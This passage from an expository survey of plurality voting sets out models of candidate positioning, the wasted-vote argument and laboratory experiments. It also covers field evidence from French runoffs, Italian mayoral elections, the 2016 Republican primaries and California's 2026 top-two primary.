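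Four candidates is the borderline case. The density of candidates at exactly 1/2 never changes, but the candidates converge on the centre. They gather in two peaks, one on each side of 1/2, that move ever closer to it.

When five or more candidates start between 1/4 and 3/4, an interval around the centre empties. If they start evenly spread between those two points, almost none remain between 0.34 and 0.66 in the long run.

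The theorem does not describe where candidates end up if they start from more extreme positions, so Tomlinson and colleagues ran simulations with 100,000 elections in each of 200 generations. With five, six or seven candidates, positions tend to gather in two clusters near 1/4 and 3/4. Four strategic candidates choose the same positions, but the simulated candidates do not plan ahead. The clusters probably form there because, when all candidates are between 1/4 and 3/4, one of the two outermost always wins, which pushes each cluster outwards to those points.

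The two-cluster pattern is less reliable than the failure to converge. With six or seven candidates, small chance asymmetries in the simulated elections can disrupt it, and with eight candidates four clusters form. The other large fields tested, with up to 50 candidates, tend towards two clusters. Tomlinson and colleagues compare the two clusters with Duverger's law, the observation that plurality rule tends to produce two main parties. The comparison is suggestive, but the model has no parties, and each election still has five or more candidates.

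The divide between four and five candidates remains when a small fraction of candidates choose positions at random, when candidates also copy winners from two generations back, and in simulations with one-peaked or two-peaked electorates. If the number of candidates varies, positions converge on the centre when most elections have fewer than five candidates.

How many candidates can converge at the centre also depends on how they copy others and where they start. If candidates copy runners-up as well as winners, even fields of three and four form two clusters. If they copy inaccurately enough, six candidates can form a single central cluster. Fields of five or more can also converge at 1/2 if enough candidates start exactly there and candidates at the same point divide the votes to their left and right instead of splitting them equally.

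### Very large fields

When very many candidates choose positions to win the largest share of the vote, their positions end up distributed like those of the voters. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of games in which players choose positions and each target goes to the nearest player. In an election, the players are candidates and the targets are voters.

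They assume that the voters' favourite positions are finite in number. With enough candidates, each candidate stands at one of those positions, and the proportion of candidates at each position approaches the proportion of voters there. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates. Frongillo and colleagues credit Osborne and Carolyn Pitchik with a similar result from 1986, for smoothly distributed voters and candidates who choose their positions at random.

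Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of voters stand at five points from left to right. A hundred candidates can then divide themselves among these points in groups of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10. Each candidate gets 1% of the vote, and anyone who moves to another group makes it larger and so gets less than 1%. All hundred tie, so if a lottery breaks the tie, the chance that the winner comes from a given point equals that point's share of the voters.

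If candidates crowded the centre, some would gain votes by moving to less crowded positions, until the number of voters per candidate was about equal everywhere. This helps to justify one assumption of the random-candidate models, that candidates and voters have the same distribution. In that case plurality rule has no centrist bias in a large field. But the argument applies only to candidates who want votes, and a candidate with 1% of the vote and no hope of winning might prefer not to run.

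### Primaries and turnout

Extreme candidates can also persist in a contest between two parties, where the general election has no vote splitting. In *Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch 2026), two candidates in each party choose positions from −3 (left) to 3 (right). Each party holds a primary, and the winners keep their positions in the general election. Voters support the nearest candidate, but are less likely to vote the farther away that candidate is. In the main example, turnout falls by a quarter with each step of distance.

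Suppose both left-wing candidates stand at −2 and both right-wing ones at 2. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning office. A left-wing candidate who moves to −1 would beat a rival at 2 in the general election, but must win the primary first.

If each of the seven positions has the same number of voters, the candidate who stays at −2 gets the voters at −2 and three quarters of those at −3. The candidate who moves to −1 gets the voters at −1 and three quarters of those at 0. The two tie in the primary, so moving raises a candidate's chance of winning office from a quarter to a half, and the extreme arrangement is not an equilibrium.

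If voters are even slightly more numerous towards the ends, the candidate who stays at −2 wins the primary, so the other no longer gains by moving. Welch calls this the primary trap. Both candidates of a party would do better if they moderated together, but one who moderates alone loses the primary. Every equilibrium at −2 and 2 therefore needs a polarised electorate, though the polarisation can be very small. The most extreme arrangement, at −3 and 3, requires almost no voters at the centre.

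The trap works only while both parties are extreme. If one party were moderate, an extreme candidate from the other would gain nothing by winning the primary, because they would lose the general election. In one example, Welch makes the right-hand half of a polarised electorate about 1% less polarised. The equilibrium at −2 and 2 disappears, and in the new equilibria the left-wing party's candidates stand at 1, to the right of the centre.

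Such a sudden change is hard to believe as a forecast. It results partly from assuming that a candidate with even slightly more support is certain to win, and it requires that voters can vote in either party's primary. Welch notes that closed primaries, in which only registered party members can vote, would prevent it.

Turnout can also draw candidates away from the centre, even without primaries. In Buisseret and Prato's model, two candidates compete for a divided majority while a third has a loyal minority that is larger than either rival's base. People abstain if no candidate appeals to them enough. Under plurality rule, each majority candidate appeals to their own base if it is larger than the group of uncommitted centrists, and to the centrists otherwise. If 45% of the majority are loyal to one candidate, 20% are loyal to the other and 35% are uncommitted, the stronger candidate moves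 towards their base and the weaker one towards the centre.

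## When voters desert candidates who cannot win

Voters can respond to vote splitting by deserting candidates who seem unable to win. If supporters of the weaker of two similar candidates switch to the stronger, the pair stop splitting the vote and their dissimilar rival loses. This is the most serious objection to the results for fixed candidate positions, which assume that everyone votes for the nearest candidate. The objection largely holds for candidates whom most voters oppose, but it does much less to show that moderates win, because voters may desert the most central candidate.

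### The wasted-vote argument

The argument goes back to the French political scientist Maurice Duverger. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) quotes his law as "The simple-majority single-ballot system favours the two-party system." Duverger explained it by two effects, which *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) summarises. The mechanical effect is the way a voting rule turns votes into seats. The psychological effect is that voters foresee this and stop supporting parties that the rule will probably shut out.

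The argument for single-office elections assumes that people vote to affect who wins, not merely to express support, and that they know and agree on which two candidates are likely to be tied or nearly tied for first place. One vote can change the winner only in such a tie or near-tie, so each voter chooses whichever of those two candidates they prefer. The other candidates lose their support, and the election becomes a two-candidate race. By the median voter theorem, the candidate nearer the median then wins.

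Cox generalised the argument to elections that fill several seats. In a district with *M* seats, *M* + 1 candidates remain viable, so a single-seat district has two.

Any of these premises can fail. Some people vote to express support, and voters may not know who is ahead. But even if they all hold, the median voter theorem applies only to the two candidates who remain, so the most central candidate can win only by being one of those two. The premises don't ensure this.

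### Expectations that confirm themselves

In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which people vote according to their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates are in contention, and the result justifies those beliefs.

Let *u*ᵢ be the value a voter places on a win by candidate *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the likelihood, in the voter's view, of a near-tie for first place between *i* and *j*. Near-ties among three candidates are so much rarer that the theory ignores them. Under plurality rule, the expected gain from voting for *i* is then proportional to

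Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all of *i*'s rivals. The voter chooses the candidate for whom this is largest.

Suppose voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and three candidates run, L at 0.25, M at 0.4 and R at 0.9. M is the most central candidate and the Condorcet winner. R is the Condorcet loser, because L would beat R with 57.5% of the vote and M would beat R with 65%. If everyone votes sincerely, L and M get 32.5% each and R wins with 35%.

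| What voters expect | L | M | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone votes sincerely) | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% | R |
| A race between M and R | 0 | 65% | 35% | M |
| A race between L and M | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0 | M |
| A race between L and R | 57.5% | 0 | 42.5% | L |
| R ahead, with L and M level behind | 31.3% | 31.3% | 37.4% | R |

Each of the last four rows is a voting equilibrium, so any of the three candidates can win, even though the voters and candidates are the same in every row.

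Even a voter at 0.4, exactly where M stands, may desert M. If the value of a winner falls by the voter's distance from them, a win by M is worth 0 to this voter, a win by L −0.15 and a win by R −0.5. If the voter thinks the race is between L and R, they choose L, because a vote for L gains 0.35 whenever it decides that race, while a vote for M hardly ever affects the result. More precisely, if a tie between L and M is very unlikely, this voter deserts M when a tie between M and R seems less than 70% as likely as one between L and R. If all voters expect a race between L and R, they all choose between those two, and M gets no votes, as they expected.

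In the last row, the vote splitting that desertion was supposed to prevent remains. L and M are equally likely to catch R, so neither candidate's supporters have a reason to switch to the other. The shares differ slightly from the sincere ones because voters between about 0.626 and 0.65 barely prefer M to R and vote for R to guard against L. R, the Condorcet loser, therefore wins by a wider margin than under sincere voting.

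This equilibrium needs L and M to be almost exactly level. In a large electorate, even a small expected lead for L makes a tie between L and R much more likely than a tie between M and R, so M's voters begin to desert M. But M is no more likely than L to get ahead, so the equilibrium's fragility does not help the centre.

Myerson and Weber also let the candidates choose positions, and found that plurality rule does little to restrict where the winner of a three-candidate race stands. Under approval voting, the winner is at the median. They distinguish campaigning that changes what voters want from campaigning that changes only who voters think can win. Under plurality rule, a candidate in L's position could win by the second kind alone.

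### Partial desertion and cycles

In real elections, the third candidate seldom loses every vote. Myatt (2007) offers a more realistic model, in which voters have imperfect information about the candidates' popularity. They therefore coordinate only partly, and the trailing challenger keeps some votes. How many voters desert depends on how popular the candidates really are, how strongly voters feel and how precise their information is.

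The number of possible equilibria also depends on what motivates voters. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, study "ethical" voters, who consider their group and not just the effect of their own ballot. In their model, an election has either an equilibrium in which everyone votes sincerely or equilibria in which two candidates get all the votes, but never both kinds. This makes the outcome less arbitrary than in the table above.

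Voters who respond to polls may never stop changing their votes. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) analyses voters who all react to the latest poll at once and allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes. One example has six voters and three candidates, Left, Centre and Right. Two voters prefer Left and two prefer Right, and all four have Centre as a close second choice. The other two prefer Centre, but one leans left and the other leans right.

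When all six voters name their favourites, the poll is a 2–2–2 tie. The four voters on the sides then switch to Centre to keep out the candidate they like least, while Centre's two supporters each switch to the side they lean towards, since voting for Centre would only preserve the tie. The next poll gives Centre four votes and the others one each, and the one after that gives Centre all six. Centre is then so far ahead that voters on each side no longer fear the other side winning, so they return to their favourites and the poll is 2–2–2 again. The cycle repeats even though Centre would beat either rival 4 to 2 in a two-way race.

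### A divided majority in the laboratory

In real elections, nobody knows exactly what voters want, so it is hard to tell a tactical vote from a sincere one. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying each participant according to which candidate wins.

*An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) recreated an election in which a majority splits its vote. In a group of 14 voters, four did best if the first majority candidate won and four if the second did, but all eight much preferred either of these candidates to the minority candidate. The other six wanted the minority candidate. If everyone votes sincerely, the minority candidate wins with six votes to four for each rival, despite being the Condorcet loser.

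Without polls, the majority found it hard to coordinate. In one session, where the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every election, 57% of the votes that majority voters cast for one of their own candidates went to their favourite and 43% to the other. Each majority candidate therefore got about four votes on average. If the eight voters had chosen independently in these proportions, the minority candidate would have won about 82% of the time. A lot of tactical voting can therefore occur without helping either majority candidate, because voters who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

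Pre-election polls made the Condorcet loser win significantly less often, but they did not always show majority voters which candidate to unite behind. The two majority candidates tied in 11 of the 48 polls in the corresponding session, and most majority voters then went back to their favourites. When the majority did unite, it was usually behind whichever of its candidates came first on the ballot, though ballot order has nothing to do with a candidate's merits or policy position. Groups that stayed together could also use their shared history to coordinate, and with polls they often alternated between the two majority candidates.

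In 1996, the same researchers compared plurality rule with approval voting and the Borda count in 288 elections. They ran six sessions with 28 people each, and three of the sessions included polls. Groups of 14 stayed together for eight elections at a time. A voter who preferred the Orange candidate earned $1.60 if Orange won, $1.20 if Green won and $0.30 if Blue, the minority candidate, won. Green's supporters had the same payoffs with Orange and Green swapped. With these payoffs, an Orange supporter who expects Blue to be in any close race should vote for Orange unless a tie between Green and Blue seems more than 1.44 times as likely as one between Orange and Blue.

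In three-candidate laboratory elections, Forsythe and colleagues found that plurality contests appeared to follow Duverger's law, with votes concentrating on two candidates, while close three-way races were common under approval voting and Borda rule. The Condorcet loser, who would lose to either rival head-to-head, still won occasionally under every rule, with and without polls. By the end of a series of elections, most votes were consistent with a single equilibrium, but that equilibrium differed between groups.

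These experiments strongly support the wasted-vote argument as a description of how people behave. They can't test whether coordination favours the centre, because the two majority candidates were equally good for the majority as a whole and neither was more central.

### Five candidates on a line

*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with candidates placed on a line. The 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal had 734 participants. Most groups had 21 voters, and six had about 63. Five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20, and the voters were spread evenly over the 21 whole-number positions. Each voter earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for each point of distance from the winner. Every group held four elections in a row under plurality rule and four under a two-round runoff,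 in which the top two candidates advance to a second vote unless one wins a majority in the first. Some groups also held four under approval voting or IRV. The experimenters announced the votes after each election and banned communication between voters.

The candidate at 10 was the Condorcet winner. The table shows who won.

| Rule | Elections | Candidate at 10 | Candidate at 6 or 14 | Candidate at 1 or 19 |
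|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 92 | 54% | 45% | 0% |
| Approval voting | 24 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| IRV | 16 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The central candidate won about half the plurality elections. With sincere voting in a group of 21, that candidate would win only one election in four, because the candidates at 6 and 14 take votes from the centre on both sides. Tactical voting therefore roughly doubled the central candidate's chances. The extreme candidates would not have won under sincere voting either, so tactical voting does not explain their failure.

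The voting records show that voters learned to desert weak candidates under plurality rule. Blais and colleagues report that sincere voting correctly predicted 69% of votes in the first election of a series but only 45% in the fourth. By then, the rule of voting for the nearer of the two leading candidates predicted 80%. The effective number of candidates, which weights candidates by their support so that two equally supported candidates count as two, fell from 4.1 to 2.5 over the four elections.

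The two leading candidates were always among the three at 6, 10 and 14, but the pair varied. Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012), in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections*, conclude that the pair was "largely due to chance". People mostly voted sincerely at first, so all five candidates got nearly equal votes, and small chance differences then determined whom everybody took seriously. The central candidate finished in the top two in 71% of plurality elections, compared with the 67% expected if the pair were drawn at random from the three, so being the Condorcet winner seems to have made little difference to who became a serious contender.

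If all voters had chosen between the top two candidates, the central candidate would also have won whenever they were one of the two. But the central candidate finished second in 22% of the elections, so voters coordinated only partially, as in Myatt's model.

### Why the other rules did not do better

A runoff should help the central candidate, who would win any second round. When Van der Straeten and colleagues applied the runoff rule to the votes from the plurality elections, the central candidate's win rate rose from 49% to 71%. In the actual runoff elections, the central candidate won only 58% of the time, counting a tie as a fraction of a win. That was not significantly different from the 49% under plurality.

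Under plurality rule, supporters of the extreme candidates at 1 and 19 sometimes had to back the central candidate at 10 because no other candidate on their side was viable. Under the runoff rule, three candidates remained viable instead of two, so these voters could move to the nearer of the candidates at 6 and 14. The central candidate's chance of winning fell from 67% in the first runoff election of a series to 48% in the fourth.

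*Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, a newer experiment, also found similar levels of coordination under plurality and runoff rules, and no significant difference in who won. This held even where sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff rule, so voters sometimes seem to have coordinated more than was rational.

The central candidate did worst under IRV, losing all 16 elections. Blais and colleagues found that about nine in ten of the comparisons between candidates on the ranked ballots were sincere, presumably because voting tactically under this rule is too complicated. Once the candidates at 1 and 19 are eliminated, 21 sincere voters give the candidates at 6 and 14 about 8.5 votes each and the candidate at 10 only four. This is a typical centre squeeze, which voters cannot prevent if they rank sincerely. However, the result comes from only four groups of voters and one arrangement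 of candidates that is very unfavourable to the centre.

Under approval voting, voters can easily work out a tactical vote and never have to abandon their favourite. All six groups elected the central candidate in both their third and fourth elections.

### How far the laboratory can be trusted

These experiments probably produce more tactical voting than real elections do. Van der Straeten and colleagues call their estimate of the psychological effect an upper bound, because the subjects were students, voted for money and could learn by repeating the same election. Blais and colleagues note that the experiments show more tactical voting than surveys do. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) cites a study of US primaries that found obvious tactical behaviour in only about 13% of voters.

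The 2018 article reports that tactical voting in experiments increases when subjects know more about the preferences and actions of others. *Information and Strategic Voting*, by Tyszler and Schram, reports the same for plurality elections with three options. The laboratory voters knew the exact distribution of opinion and the exact votes in the last election, which no real electorate does.

### When desertion helps moderates

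Suppose all voters name their favourite candidate in an accurate poll, then vote for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. This makes plurality voting work like a two-round runoff with sincere voting. The Condorcet loser can't win, except through a tie. When voters are symmetric about the centre, the winner is never more extreme than under sincere plurality voting, because the poll leader can lose only to a runner-up nearer the centre.

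With three candidates, this procedure is the same as IRV, which elects clearly more moderate winners than sincere plurality voting when candidates' positions are random. So the wasted-vote argument has considerable force in three-way races, if polls are accurate and voters act on them.

In the field of four at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, D and C lead the polls, and voters who choose between them elect C, the Condorcet winner. But A is only 2.5 points behind C, so a small polling error could lead voters to see A as D's main challenger instead. A would also beat D, but A is less central than C.

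With four or more candidates, an accurate poll can also lead voters to desert the moderates. In the earlier field at 0.05, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.94, the two candidates near the centre split its votes, so the other two lead the poll. Voters then choose between those two, and the candidate at 0.94 wins with 50.5%. The same can happen with the outer two candidates as close to the edges as we like. The centre needs one recognised leader before the poll, because a poll of first choices can't identify one when two moderates are about equally popular.

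The strongest simulated evidence that desertion helps comes from work by Lehtinen, which *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) reviews. Voters in these simulations receive imprecise signals of the support for each of three candidates. Tactical voting under plurality rule raises the chance of electing the candidate with the highest total utility from about 35% to as much as 95%, though the improvement is smaller when voters' utilities for the different candidates are less correlated. Coordination should work best when the signals reflect the candidates' real support, as they do here.

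Desertion harms moderates when voters judge who can win by something other than current preferences, such as which parties came first and second in the last election. Suppose candidates stand at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.88. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidate at 0.5 wins with 39% of the vote, and would beat either rival head-to-head with about 70%. But if all voters believe that only the other two can win, they all desert the centrist, and the candidate at 0.88 wins with 51%.

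The most committed centrists would be slow to desert. A voter at 0.5 finds the two rivals almost equally bad, so this voter deserts the centrist only if a tie between the rivals seems about 58 times as likely as a tie between the centrist and each rival. Voters nearer the boundaries care much more about which rival wins, so they leave earlier. As they leave, the centrist's chances fall, which gives the remaining supporters more reason to leave.

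Polls do not necessarily correct a mistaken belief that the centrist cannot win. People who have given up on the centrist may tell a pollster how they intend to vote instead of whom they like best, and Forsythe and colleagues found in 1996 that subjects seemed to answer polls tactically. A poll of voting intentions would then put the centrist last and reinforce that belief.

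## What real elections show

In a real plurality election, each ballot records only one name, so we cannot tell from the count alone whether vote splitting elected an extreme candidate, even if the winner had less than half the vote. We also need to know where the candidates stood and whom the losing candidates' supporters would have chosen instead.

*Trump is not a (Condorcet) loser!* (Woon, Craig and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three imaginary Republican primaries in which Donald Trump gets 40% of the vote and Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio get 30% each.

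| What Cruz's and Rubio's voters think | Trump against either rival | Trump is |
|---|---|---|
| Trump is the worst of the three | loses 40–60 | the Condorcet loser |
| Trump is the second best | wins 70–30 | the Condorcet winner |
| The other two candidates are equally good | leads 40–30, with 30% indifferent | neither |

The plurality count is the same in every row, but vote splitting elected a candidate most voters opposed only in the first, so the count alone cannot show whether this happened. Some well-known complaints about real results have the same problem. Maskin and Sen (2016), in *How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump*, object that India's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won a majority of seats with 31% of the vote. But although 69% voted for other parties, that does not show whether most voters preferred any one of those parties to the BJP.

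Ballots sometimes record voters' second choices, as in Alaska in 2022, where voters ranked the candidates. Otherwise researchers have to estimate them. In *Why Donald Trump Should Be a Fervent Advocate of Using Ranked-Choice Voting*, Cervas and Grofman used a statistical model built from national surveys to predict how third-party voters would have voted in 2020 without their candidate. They conclude that Trump would probably have won at least Arizona and Georgia if the Libertarian, Jo Jorgensen, had not run. Such estimates depend on the model because the election without the third-party candidate never took place. The best evidence comes from places where an electoral rule produces races with and without an additional candidate in otherwise similar constituencies.

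### What a third candidate costs the nearest rival

French elections for parliament and for local councils come close to this. If nobody wins outright in the first round, the top two candidates go through to a second round a week later, along with the third-placed candidate if they got votes from at least 12.5% of registered citizens. The second round is a plurality election, with two candidates in some constituencies and three in others.

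Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive voting and its cost*, compare races where the third-placed candidate just reached 12.5% of registered citizens with races where that candidate just missed it. The two groups should be alike in other respects, because no campaign can control its candidate's vote share that precisely. The data cover 7,257 races from eight parliamentary elections since 1978 and the local elections of 2011 and 2015.

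Some third-placed candidates who qualify withdraw. Near the threshold, 91% of those from the same political camp as one of the top two withdrew, usually because allied parties had agreed on it, while 85% of those from a different camp stayed in. Parties therefore prevent most vote splitting between the closest allies, and the study measures its effects between candidates who have similar positions but aren't allied.

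The third candidate takes most votes from whoever stands nearest. The table shows the losses in percentage points of registered citizens.

| Where the third candidate stands | Usual line-up | Loss for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| To the right of both | Far right joins left and right | Right 5.2, left 2.5 |
| To the left of both | Left joins right and far right | Right 8.6, far right not significant |
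| Between them | Right joins left and far right | Left 7.1, far right 5.6 |

In the first two rows, the third candidate's entry leaves the nearest rival between two opponents. The difference between the two losses is only weakly significant in the first row but clear in the second.

Pons and Tricaud test whether this changes who wins in races like those in the first two rows, keeping only those in which the third candidate's camp was the weakest in the first round. Among these races near the threshold, the nearest rival won about 66% of those without a third candidate. A third candidate lowered that chance by 19.2 percentage points, changing the winner in about one race in five. Three other versions of the calculation give falls of 10, 18 and 21 points, and the 10-point fall is not statistically significant.

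Pons and Tricaud argue that the third candidate's defeated neighbour was probably the Condorcet winner. This neighbour would have beaten the other leader in a two-way race, had more first-round votes than the third candidate, and was more likely than the third candidate to win over the remaining voters.

This is strong evidence that the middle candidate of three can lose because of vote splitting. It is weaker evidence that vote splitting produces extreme winners, because who benefits depends on who is running. The left gains when a far-right candidate joins a race between left and right, but the far right gains when a left-wing candidate joins a race between right and far right. The study also sorts candidates into camps without measuring their distance from the median voter, so a mainstream left-wing winner may be no farther from the centre than the defeated right-wing candidate.

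### Supporters who would have stayed at home

The French results also show how much the assumption of full turnout matters. Having a third candidate raised turnout by 4.0 percentage points and cut blank and spoiled ballots by 3.7, so the share of registered citizens who voted for a candidate rose by 7.8 points. The top two candidates' combined share fell by 6.9 points. The third candidate therefore won the votes of about 14.7% of registered citizens, and on balance slightly more than half of those votes came from people who would otherwise not have voted for anyone.

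In the spatial model, when a candidate withdraws, each of that candidate's voters moves to a neighbouring candidate, but in these French races fewer than half did. Adding the votes of two similar losers and comparing the total with the winner's can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a split.

The voters also deserted weak candidates less than the wasted-vote argument predicts. Although they knew from the official first-round result a week earlier who was behind, third candidates who stayed in the race won 25.6% of the second-round vote on average. Even where the third camp had trailed each of the leading two by at least ten points, the third candidate's presence took 13.2 points from the top two. The effect was no smaller where the top two were close or where people followed the news more.

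Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people value voting for their favourite for its own sake. Paid laboratory subjects have less reason to do so. The threshold of 12.5% of registered citizens equalled about 22% of the votes cast for candidates in an average first round, so the candidates who met it were strong and had committed followings. Voters may be more willing to abandon a candidate with only 5%.

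Other field evidence suggests that some voters do vote tactically. Pons and Tricaud cite Thomas Fujiwara's 2011 study of Brazilian cities, which found that the top two candidates got more votes in single-round elections than in runoffs. They also report that most survey-based estimates put the share of tactical voters below 20%, while a study of German voters, who cast one vote for a party and one for a local candidate, put it at about a third. Tactical voting therefore reduces vote splitting in real elections but does not come close to eliminating it.

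### When parties join forces to avoid a split

Candidates and parties can also anticipate a split and avoid it by running together. The results then show no split, but the threat of one may still have shifted the winner's policy.

Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2016) explain how in *Moderating Political Extremism*. Suppose everybody votes sincerely, two moderate parties stand at 0.2 and 0.8 with 35% of voters each, and two extreme parties stand at 0 and 1 with 15% each.

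If the two right-wing parties run a joint candidate in a single-round plurality election, they get 50%, and left-wing parties that run separately lose with 35% and 15%. The moderate left therefore has to join with the extreme left, and the same holds on the right. This lets an extreme party that could never win alone bargain for a joint platform between its own position and the moderates'. The winner is then farther from the centre than 0.2 or 0.8, even though each side has only one candidate.

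In a runoff, the moderate left can run alone because its 35% is enough to reach the second round, where the extreme left's supporters prefer it to the right-wing candidate. It doesn't need to give the extreme left anything in return for standing aside.

Since 1993, Italian towns with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants have elected their mayors in a single round, and larger towns have used a runoff. To compare the two systems, Bordignon and colleagues estimated what changes at the threshold, using data on 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns with between 10,000 and 20,000 inhabitants.

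Just above the threshold, about one more candidate runs for mayor, an increase of 29%. Before 1993, when all these towns voted under the same rules, the number of party lists did not change there.

The influence of extremists was harder to measure, since many candidates ran under purely local labels. Bordignon and colleagues used the tax on business property, which left-wing mayors set about 0.2 percentage points higher than right-wing ones. If extreme parties have more influence in single-round towns, the tax rate there should swing more widely when power changes hands. At the threshold, the variance of the tax rate from one mayoral term to the next is indeed 61% lower under the runoff, and the variance between towns of similar size is 71% lower. Mayors stayed in office for about the same time under both rules, so more frequent changes of power do not explain the larger swings in single-round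 towns.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Six ways of estimating the effect on variance over time all show a reduction, but the largest is almost three times the smallest. A steadier tax rate is also only indirect evidence of moderation. More direct evidence comes from the roughly half of elections in which the researchers could identify the parties. The main far-left party, Rifondazione Comunista, was more than twice as likely to run without the centre-left in runoff towns. This comparison is less precise because some of the towns may have had no local branch of the party.

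The prediction also depends on conditions that Italy met in those years. Moderate voters on the two sides were far apart, so the two moderate parties would not join each other, and each was larger than the extreme party on its side. If the extremists had been the larger group, a runoff could have strengthened them. Bordignon and colleagues also warn that a runoff may help extreme parties survive in the long run, because the first round gives them publicity they would lose inside a larger party.

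Still, these towns are good evidence that plurality rule can help extremists even if they never win an election. Looking only for extreme winners with a small share of the vote would miss this effect. The runoff towns had more candidates and steadier policy, which suggests that a larger field isn't necessarily harmful if the rule includes a second count.

### The 2016 Republican primaries

In a primary, nobody can easily make the weaker candidates join forces. When Scott Walker left the race for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination in September 2015, he urged others to withdraw too, so that voters could unite behind one alternative to Trump. Most of the other candidates stayed in the race, and Trump won the nomination.

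Maskin and Sen, both winners of the Nobel prize in economics, argued in April 2016 that splitting might explain this. In the first 17 states that Trump won, he always had less than half the vote, and in Arkansas only 33%. He faced several opponents each time, so one of them might well have beaten him alone. As an illustration, they imagine a primary with these rankings:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
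|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Cruz |
| 35% | Cruz | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Cruz | Trump |

In these hypothetical rankings, Trump wins the plurality vote, while John Kasich comes last even though he would beat Trump 60–40 and Cruz 65–35. This is a centre squeeze. Maskin (2017), in *A Better Way to Choose Presidents*, later stated more firmly that mainstream candidates had divided the vote and so given Trump a path to the nomination.

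The argument depends on how Republicans ranked the candidates, which few pollsters asked about. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2016), in *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, found only four published polls with head-to-head questions that went beyond the two leading candidates. Two polls from early March 2016 support Maskin and Sen. Woon and colleagues ran their own survey of Republican voters between 21 January and 8 February, and also used a pilot for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The table gives Trump's share first.

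| Survey | Respondents | Against Cruz | Against Rubio | Against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woon and colleagues, January–February | 755 | 48–46 | 48–47 | Bush 54–38, Christie 55–36, Carson 49–42 |
| ANES pilot, January | 440 | 51–44 | 51–45 | Bush 61–35, Carson 48–47 |
| ABC News/Washington Post, March | 400 | 41–54 | 45–51 | – |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal, March | 397 | 40–57 | 43–56 | Kasich 40–57 |

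In the January and February surveys, Trump led every rival. Woon and colleagues count a candidate as beating a rival only if more than half of all respondents, including the undecided, prefer that candidate. By that standard, Trump tied with some rivals and lost to none. They conclude that he did not win merely because Republicans split their votes, and that a united opposition would probably not have stopped him.

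They also question the March polls. Respondents could not say that they liked two candidates equally, so some of the apparent opposition to Trump may have come from people with no real preference. The NBC poll may also be an outlier. Among ten polls from around that time, it showed the lowest share for Trump (30%, against an average of 40.4%) and the highest for Cruz.

These criticisms weaken the NBC result more than the ABC one. In the ABC poll, Cruz led Trump by 13 points, which chance would not easily produce in a sample of that size, though it could easily produce Rubio's six-point lead.

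The two sides also surveyed voters at different times. The earlier surveys ended before the second state had voted, and by March several candidates had left the race. Quite possibly, nobody could have clearly beaten Trump in January, but Cruz could have in March. Woon and colleagues did not ask about Kasich, the candidate in Maskin and Sen's example. All four samples were national, while the nomination depended on separate contests in each state.

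The claim that a split field nominated Trump is plausible on the March data but unproven, and the earlier data count against it. The surveys also do not show where Republicans placed the candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard finds signs that the early field did not fit on a single line. In a poll from spring 2015, Walker led Jeb Bush, Bush led Cruz and Cruz led Walker, which cannot happen if voters have single-peaked preferences on one line. But the poll had only 355 respondents, so all three leads could be due to chance.

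In *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, Potthoff and Munger (2021) used survey ratings of the candidates to study the whole presidential contest and found that Trump was apparently the Condorcet loser. This does not contradict Woon and colleagues, because a candidate may do well among Republicans and still lose to every rival among all voters. Potthoff and Munger blame the combination of party primaries with the Electoral College, the state-by-state system for choosing the president.

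### California's 2026 primary for governor

California holds a single primary for candidates of every party, and the two with the most votes go on to the general election in November. Vote splitting can therefore leave the side with more voters without a candidate in the general election. If 60% of voters divide equally among five Democrats and 40% between two Republicans, each Democrat gets 12%, each Republican gets 20%, and both Republicans advance.

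Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, advanced from California's June 2026 primary for governor, despite much earlier talk of a November contest between two members of the same party (Christopher and Kuang, 2026, *The top-two primary was supposed to change California politics. Did it flop?*). Early counts had put them and Tom Steyer, another Democrat, in front (CBS News, 2026, *California governor's race narrows as Hilton, Becerra take early lead over Steyer*).

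Christopher (2026) reports in *Five takeaways from California’s election, from Congress to the governor’s race* that voters consolidated behind their parties' leading candidates. The Turlock Journal (2026) version calls the election a good night for "normie Democrats", which suggests that mainstream candidates gained from this consolidation.

The result is what the wasted-vote argument predicts, and it contrasts with the French runoffs, where voters stayed with candidates who were clearly behind. But it is a single case, and vote totals cannot show how many Californians gave up a favourite to support Becerra and how many liked him best anyway.

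### Two-candidate general elections

In a two-candidate general election, where the median voter theorem applies, a party should pay for nominating an extreme candidate.

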